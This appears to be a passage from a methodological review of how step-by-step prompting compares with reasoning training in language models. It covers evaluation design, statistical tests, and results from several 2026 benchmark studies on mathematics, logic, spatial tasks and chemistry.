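Giving both models the same prompt is not necessarily fair, because the wording may be familiar to one and strange to the other. Giving each model its best prompt is also defensible, but then evaluators should search for a good prompt for the instruction-tuned model, as the developers of the reasoning-trained model have already done for theirs. Evaluators can avoid choosing between the two methods by reporting results for both. Prompts should be tuned on different questions from those used for scoring, because otherwise the models most sensitive to wording will benefit most.

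Prompt wording can also remove most of one model's lead over an unrelated model. On SpatialViz-Bench, changing the step-by-step prompt lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and cut its lead over the reasoning-trained QvQ-72B-preview from 4.4 points to 0.2.

Studies also put the instruction in different places. Kancheti and colleagues put it in the system prompt and the request to choose an option in the user's message. Pushkin and colleagues put the instruction at the start of the model's reply, which is a stronger intervention than a request. Neither team tested the same sentence in both places, so their results cannot show how much placement matters.

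An evaluator could easily test the effect of placement by putting the same sentence in the system prompt, at the end of the user's message, and at the start of the reply in turn, keeping the model and everything else the same. Until an evaluator has done this for the models in question, a gain measured with a reply opening is poor evidence of what a line in a system prompt will do.

### Size, training data and backbone

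Even with perfect prompts and scoring, two unrelated models differ in too many ways for their scores to reveal the effect of reasoning training. Even differences in size are hard to correct for, because accuracy does not follow size closely enough. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, the accuracy of Qwen3 models rose from 50.0% to 70.2% between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but fell from 86.5% to 84.1% between 14 and 32 billion.

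To limit these differences, researchers usually compare models that share a size and a starting point but differ in their later training, such as Kimi-VL's two versions or the eight spatial models and their backbone. One pair is not enough for a general conclusion, since Srivastava and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning was less accurate than Phi-4 on basic arithmetic but that Phi-4-mini-reasoning was more accurate than Phi-4-mini. The models' earlier training is also worth checking. Olmo 3 Instruct, for instance, learned from reasoning traces before its developers trained it to answer without them.

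Models built on the same backbone still differ in their training data. ViGoRL trained on about 32,000 questions about space and motion, while Vision-R1 trained on 200,000 written chains of thought and then on 10,000 problems, mostly mathematical. If either model does better than the backbone on a spatial test, the gain could come from learning to reason or from more training on similar questions.

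Ordinary training on similar questions can raise accuracy substantially. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 6,900 question-and-answer pairs from the training portion of OmniSpatial, and its accuracy on the test portion rose from 40.3% to 48.1%. This 7.8-point gain is larger than the lead of any reasoning-trained model in the opening table. Training on 200,000 questions made from templates added only 1.3 points.

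The changes also vary by benchmark. On MindCube, where models combine several views of a scene, TreeVGR scored 9 points higher than the backbone did without the instruction, but on the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench it scored 9 points lower. The average change therefore depends on which benchmarks the evaluator includes.

A third model would help to separate the effect of learning to reason from the effect of extra practice. Developers could train it from the same backbone, on the same questions and for as many steps as the reasoning-trained model, but reward it only for short answers or show it only short answers. The difference between these two trained models would then come from learning to reason at length, while the third model's difference from the backbone would come from the extra training on the questions.

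### A grid of six conditions

A small experiment can address most of these problems at once. An instruction-tuned model and a closely related reasoning-trained model answer the same questions under three prompts: a direct-answer prompt, a prompt with no instruction about reasoning, and a step-by-step prompt. All six conditions use the same token limit, which includes any hidden reasoning, and the same rule for extracting answers. In the table, I stands for the instruction-tuned model and R for the reasoning-trained one.

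| Contrast | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| I step-by-step − I direct | The value of written steps to the untrained model, if its direct answers contain none |
| I step-by-step − I no instruction | What the sentence adds to the model's default behaviour |
| I no instruction − I direct | What the model gains from reasoning unasked |
| R no instruction − I no instruction | What the further training gives a user who adds nothing to the prompt |
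| R step-by-step − I step-by-step | What the training adds beyond telling the model to reason |
| R direct − I direct | What the training changed apart from written reasoning, such as knowledge or perception |
| (R step-by-step − R direct) − (I step-by-step − I direct) | Whether the training made written steps more useful |

The direct condition has to work for both models. It fails if the reasoning-trained model cannot answer briefly, which happened with GThinker under the base prompt, or if the evaluator cannot turn off the model's hidden reasoning. In either case, the contrasts that use that model's direct answers cannot be interpreted, but the other five remain usable.

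Kancheti and colleagues filled in part of such a grid. R1-Onevision is the clearest case because its own reasoning prompt was identical to the one the backbone received.

| | No instruction | Step-by-step | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 62.68% | 59.68% | −3.00 |
| R1-Onevision | 47.84% | 46.88% | −0.96 |
| Effect of the training | −14.84 | −12.80 | +2.04 |

The training was associated with much lower accuracy under both prompts, although unreadable answers may explain part of this, and with a smaller loss from the instruction. ThinkLite, under its own prompt, also lost less from the instruction, but it was not less accurate than the backbone. It was level with the backbone when neither received the instruction (+0.06) and 2.93 points ahead when both were told to reason. The grid suggests that ThinkLite's training mostly removed the harm that the instruction did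 to the backbone. Quoted alone, the 2.93 would suggest that the training had improved the model's spatial judgement. The bottom-right figure could also be small because R1-Onevision reasoned under both prompts, so the full grid also needs a condition in which the model answers directly.

Because every condition uses the same questions, the evaluator can use a paired test, which looks only at questions where two conditions disagree. If b is the number that only the first condition got right and c the number that only the second did, then:

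z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

A z value beyond about 2 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Kimi-VL's thinking version solved 50 more problems than the prompted version. If their results differed on 150 problems, split 100 to 50, z is 4.1. If they differed on 500, split 275 to 225, z is 2.2. Each version's total is the same in both cases, so readers cannot judge how strong the evidence is from published accuracies alone. Releasing the result for each question would let them calculate z.

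The evaluator must also say what counts as one observation. Kimi-VL's instruction-tuned version solved 382 problems directly and 282 with the instruction. Even if it never solved the same problem both times, the two conditions would disagree on 664 problems, giving a z of 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.0001. Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.019 for this loss, so they must have used another test, perhaps one that compares whole tasks. Counting each problem as an observation tests whether the result would recur on more problems of the same kinds, while counting each task tests whether it would carry over to new kinds of problem, which is harder to show with only 12 tasks.

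Detecting a small effect takes many questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ between two conditions, an evaluator needs roughly 7.8 × d ÷ Δ² questions, where d is the share of questions on which the conditions disagree. If they disagree on 20% of questions, detecting a three-point difference takes 7.8 × 0.20 ÷ 0.03², or about 1,700 questions. The last contrast in the grid subtracts one gain from another, so it includes the noise in both. If the two gains vary independently and are equally noisy, detecting a three-point difference between them takes about twice as many questions, or nearly 3,500.

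## How much of the gap to reasoning-trained models can an instruction close?

In the most direct recent test, which used difficult mathematics, the instruction closed about a sixth of the gap. Calculating this share requires three accuracies on the same questions: D for the model without the instruction, P with it, and T with trained reasoning.

share of the gap closed = (P − D) ÷ (T − D)

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, found that with built-in reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25.0% of 80 competition problems without an instruction to reason step by step and 36.3% with one in the system prompt. With built-in reasoning at high effort, it solved 97.5%. The instruction therefore closed 11.3 points of a 72.5-point gap, or 16%. The model also generated far more text with built-in reasoning, averaging 5,526 tokens compared with 906 under the instruction.

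The share would probably be larger with a stricter baseline. The default prompt allowed a concise solution, and the model averaged 442 tokens, so D already includes some written working. Turning off built-in reasoning also doesn't undo the training behind it. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted 113 tokens that signal reflection in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 problems with its reasoning mode off, and none in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers. Most other studies lack one of the three accuracies or take them from different models.

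### Eight prompting techniques on ten datasets

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared direct prompting with seven other techniques on about 4,300 multiple-choice questions. They tested 27 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and ran all eight techniques on 12 of them. Of those 12, eight were Llama, Mistral and Granite models with no reasoning requested, and four were GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled. The table shows each technique's gain over direct prompting in percentage points.

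| Technique | What the prompt asks for | No reasoning requested | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Analogical | Invent and solve three similar questions first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Gather information, make a plan, then answer | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Chain of thought | "Let me think step by step." | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Expert role | Think step by step as a reliability engineer | +4.25 | −0.50 |
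| Inductive | Use step-by-step inductive reasoning | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Self-Generate | Write a background document and answer from it | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Prompt-Repeat | Nothing new; the question appears several times | −1.15 | −0.39 |

Direct prompting scored 48.27% in the first group and 70.84% in the second. All five techniques that ask for reasoning helped the first group, with no statistically clear difference between their gains. Preet and colleagues infer that the techniques all work by making the model write out its working before it answers, and that the details of the prompt add little. Repeating the question made the prompt longer but didn't help, which is evidence against prompt length as the cause.

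None of the seven techniques beat direct prompting in the second group. Self-Generate did significantly worse, and the differences for the other six could be due to chance. This result fits the small and sometimes negative effects that Meincke and colleagues measured in reasoning-trained models.

A gain of about four points is small next to the gains in mathematics, partly because of the choice of questions. The average weights the ten datasets equally, and most of them cover subjects such as medicine, industrial sensors and graduate-level knowledge. The baseline also matters, because the models were asked to give only the answer letter but were not forced to, and Ariel and colleagues found that this kind of baseline can hide much of the gain.

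The ranking also depends on which answer in a response is scored. Under Self-Analogical, the model must answer each practice question and then the real one, all in the same format. Preet and colleagues scored the last answer in each response. Scoring the first would have lowered the technique's accuracy from 52.96% to 22.50% and moved it from best to worst.

### Why 4.4 points out of 12.7 is not a share

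Preet and colleagues also measured the effect of turning on built-in reasoning. With a budget of 8,192 reasoning tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose 12.74 points, from 61.20% to 73.94%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.10 points, reaching 70.22%. The logs contained no reasoning tokens from either model when reasoning was set to off.

Preet and colleagues never gave GPT-5.4 the step-by-step instruction, and the instruction's 4.41-point gain comes from eight other models. Dividing that gain by GPT-5.4's 12.74 points is therefore a poor way to estimate how much of the gap the instruction closes. The result is 35%, but dividing by Claude's 2.10 points instead gives 210%.

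The two averages also weight questions differently. The 30 AIME 2025 questions carry a tenth of the weight in the 4.41-point average, which counts datasets equally, but less than 1% in GPT-5.4's, which counts questions equally. An evaluator could measure how much of GPT-5.4's gap the instruction closes by adding just one condition, with reasoning off and the instruction on.

A larger reasoning budget made little difference once reasoning was on. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.48 to 2.10 points across four models, which on average used 7% to 20% of the larger budget. With the smaller budget, Claude Sonnet 4 used 406 reasoning tokens per question and scored 68.11%, the same as without reasoning.

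The gap varies by task as well as by model. On the commonsense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 3.3 points. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on the American law school entrance exam, where reasoning added 3.9 points on logical reasoning and 0.2 on reading comprehension.

### Two pairs of siblings on everyday logic

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions of Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 30B, with both versions of each model trained from the same base. The models judged whether one statement followed from another in 200 short inferences.

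In 120 of these, formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. In standard logic, "you must tell the truth" implies "you must tell the truth or lie", a conclusion most people would reject. People conclude from "you may have cake or fruit" that they may have cake, though this does not follow in the standard logic of permission. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the everyday judgement.

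| Inference accepted by | Olmo Instruct, told to reason | Olmo Think | Qwen3 Instruct, told to reason | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Formal logic only | 42.5% | 22.5% | 66.7% | 2.5% |
| Everyday judgement only | 47.9% | 34.6% | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

Across all 200 inferences, the prompted model matched everyday judgement more often than its reasoning-trained counterpart, by about 9 points for Olmo and 18 for Qwen3. These scores are not accuracies, because the prompt asked only whether one statement follows from the other, and a formal answer to that question is defensible. The researchers also based the everyday labels on the literature on logic and language, without surveying people.

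One passage in the study gives Qwen3 Thinking's size as 80 billion parameters, which would rule out a shared base with the 30-billion Instruct model. This is almost certainly a typo, because the results tables and sample responses all use the 30-billion name, and *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the Thinking and Instruct versions of that size as one series. The Olmo pair may be a less clean comparison than the Qwen3 pair. If Olmo 3.1 was trained the same way as Olmo 3, its Instruct version had already learned from reasoning traces.

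The step-by-step instruction closed only part of the gap between the Instruct models and their reasoning-trained counterparts. On the 120 disputed inferences, it raised Qwen3 Instruct's share of formal answers from 26.4% to 32.2%, closing 13% of the gap to Qwen3 Thinking's 72.2%. For Olmo, it closed 29% of the gap. Naming the standard to apply had a much larger effect. The next table shows the share of formal answers when the prompt named no standard, asked for everyday interpretation, or asked for strict formal logic.

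| Model | No standard named | Everyday | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Instruct, told to reason | 33.9% | 27.5% | 91.9% |
| Olmo Think | 66.7% | 24.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 Instruct, told to reason | 32.2% | 15.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 72.2% | 23.6% | 99.4% |

Ozeki and colleagues emphasise that no prompt made the models follow everyday judgement completely. Still, the gap between the Qwen3 models fell from 40 points to 9 under the everyday prompt and 2 under the formal one. Most of the original gap came from which standard the models used by default, which a sentence in the prompt can change.

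*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift by changing how much the same model reasoned, rather than by comparing sibling models. People who hear "some boys play" usually conclude that not all of them do. Reasoning made Qwen3-32B draw such conclusions from "some" 51.3 points less often. Of 40 open models, 30 became more literal about "some" or "or", and four became less literal. Qwen3-8B nevertheless got better at understanding indirect answers, so reasoning did not weaken its grasp of conversation in general.

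The effect also depended on the length of the reasoning. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 128 tokens, its rate of "not all" conclusions was 37.2 points higher than without reasoning. The rate fell below the no-reasoning level only when the budget exceeded 512 tokens. A short prompted chain may therefore change an answer in the opposite direction from a long trained one.

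### Predicting which research idea will succeed

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) asked models which of two research ideas had scored higher on a benchmark. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times, so random guessing would score 25%. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a step-by-step instruction and turned on Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning.

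| Test set | Llama, no instruction | Llama, told to reason | Qwen3, reasoning off | Qwen3, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, 869 pairs | 30.0% | 27.4% | 20.1% | 25.3% |
| Other fields, 705 pairs | 3.8% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 12.6% |
| Independent, 1,750 pairs | 12.8% | 36.3% | 2.7% | 20.1% |

Mule and colleagues conclude from the first row that models trained to reason benefit more reliably. Qwen3 gained on all three sets, but its five-point gain on the main set only brought it to the level of guessing. Llama lost a net 23 pairs on that set. By the paired test, that loss would be statistically significant only if its results under the two conditions differed on fewer than about 135 pairs. On the other two sets, the instruction helped Llama more than built-in reasoning helped Qwen3.

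Some of these gains may have little to do with judging ideas better. A model that always picks the first idea scores zero under this rule, so the scores near 3% show a strong preference for one position. Weakening that preference could raise a score towards 25% without improving judgement. On the two additional sets, Llama's 36.3% is the only score with reasoning that is clearly above the 25% expected from guessing.

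### Mathematics, facts and space

Qwen's sibling models show how much the value of reasoning training depends on the task. The first four rows come from *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*. The last comes from *Thinking in Structures* (2026), which introduces SSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about structures in images.

| Test | Model | Instruct | Thinking | Difference |
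|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 235B | 70.3% | 92.3% | +22.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 30B | 61.3% | 80.5% | +19.2 |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | Qwen3 235B | 54.3% | 47.0% | −7.3 |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | Qwen3 30B | 22.1% | 19.2% | −2.9 |
| SSI-Bench | Qwen3-VL 30B | 20.6% | 22.5% | +1.9 |

The Instruct models' high scores on AIME suggest that they already write out much of their working, yet a gap of about 20 points remains. There is no gap on factual questions. The spatial gap is so small that the share of it an instruction closes would be unstable. For example, an instruction that lowered the Instruct model's score by three points would close about −160% of the gap. A loss of that size is realistic, since it is close to the average that Kancheti and colleagues measured in models with public weights.

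Averages across tasks can hide large effects on individual spatial tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) turned on built-in reasoning in 12 open vision-language models. The models' average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.6% on a packaging task but fell from 29.2% to 20.2% on judging volume. Reasoning was limited to 1,024 tokens, so unfinished reasoning may explain part of the drop. On the multi-view questions in *VIEW2SPACE* (2026), reasoning had mixed effects across three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

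Output limits can also distort comparisons between sibling models. *RoboReason* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct beat its Thinking sibling on robotics tasks with a similar token budget, and attributes this to the Thinking model often running out of tokens before answering. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning on and off. At a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with reasoning off and 18.0% with it on, and 98.6% of the responses with reasoning on hit the limit. The two modes had equal accuracy only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, when the model used an average of 744 tokens with reasoning on and 153 with it off.

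*OraclePhys* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of reasoning from that of practice. It used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same ancestor on structural mechanics problems, one with reasoning and one without. On 150 questions, the reasoning model scored 70.7% and the non-reasoning model 76.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning model had first needed extra training to restore its ability to reason, and that training lowered its score by 7.3 points. Its reasoning chains were only about 170 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning.

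### Telling a trained model to think more

An instruction might still improve a model that has already had reasoning training, even if it cannot replace that training. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, using the task of predicting the product of a chemical reaction. They trained Qwen3-8B first to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model, Kimi K3, then on its own correct answers, and finally to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones.

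After each stage, the researchers told the model to commit to its first well-supported answer, to consider alternatives, or to think more. After the first stage, responses averaged 488 tokens without an instruction, 451 when the model was told to commit, and 651 when it was told to think more. Asking for alternatives made phrases such as "wait" about 2.4 times as common. But none of the instructions raised accuracy at any stage, and most lowered it by up to about a point.

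Aneesh and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B had learned from the Kimi K3 traces to rarely reconsider its reasoning. Only 11% of those traces contained a phrase that signals backtracking. Qwen3-8B used such phrases in every response before it was trained on the traces, and in about 13% afterwards. It could still produce the phrases when asked, but it didn't use them to find its mistakes.

### Existing reasoning or new ability

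There are two main explanations for why reasoning training achieves more than an instruction does. The training may mainly make a model more likely to use reasoning abilities it already has, as Venhoff and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning, or it may add abilities that no instruction can bring out.

Repeated sampling helps to distinguish them. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in nine attempts is:

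best of nine = 1 − (1 − p)⁹

Suppose training raises p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, from 20% to 60%. The chance of at least one correct answer in nine attempts rises only from 87% to almost 100%, because the model could already find the answer. If p instead rises from zero to 30%, the chance of at least one correct answer rises from zero to 96%. This method suits problems with many possible answers, because on a four-option question, guessing alone would succeed at least once in nine attempts 92% of the time.

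Aneesh and colleagues' experiment contains evidence for both explanations. During the two stages in which Qwen3-8B learned from its own answers, its accuracy on a single attempt rose by about 13 points, but its best-of-nine accuracy rose by only about 4. Those stages mostly raised the probability of answers the model could already find. The first stage, training on Kimi K3's traces, looks more like added ability. It raised accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%, while showing the original model worked examples in the prompt left it at 1% to 2%.

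Qwen3-8B had already been trained to reason, so it probably gained more in chemistry than in reasoning. It also learned the dataset's conventions, such as often leaving out the substance that drives a reaction. The same traces raised the larger Qwen3.8-27B from 26.3% to 79.0%, but part of that improvement came from learning to reach an answer within the token limit, which fewer than half of its original responses had done.

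Training can also raise accuracy without adding reasoning. Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to name the better research idea with no written steps, and its score on the main test rose from 20.1% to 77.1%. A second version, trained to reason before answering with worked traces and then reinforcement learning, reached 71.4%. A third, trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored 72.7% even though it stopped writing coherent reasoning partway through training. A large gain from "reasoning training" on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason better.

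The strongest evidence for existing ability comes from base models. Wang and colleagues matched the effect of reinforcement learning with a two-token opening, and Venhoff and colleagues closed most of the gap by steering. In the second comparison, however, the reasoning-trained models received the instruction "Please reason step by step", while the base models received only the question. Giving the base models an instruction might have closed some of the same gap.

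Imitating reasoning traces may also change a model more than reinforcement learning does. Kou and colleagues tested how often versions of Olmo 3 took "some" to mean "not all" when they answered without reasoning. The rate was 75.6% for the base model and 78.2% after reinforcement learning on mathematics, but 39.7% after training on reasoning traces. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering reproduced much less of the improvement in distilled models. The direction of the change varies, though. In a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 41.0% to 85.9%.

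The step-by-step prompt closed only 16% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the same weights solved 97.5% of the problems with built-in reasoning on. A small gain from an instruction therefore does not show that a model lacks the ability to solve the problems.
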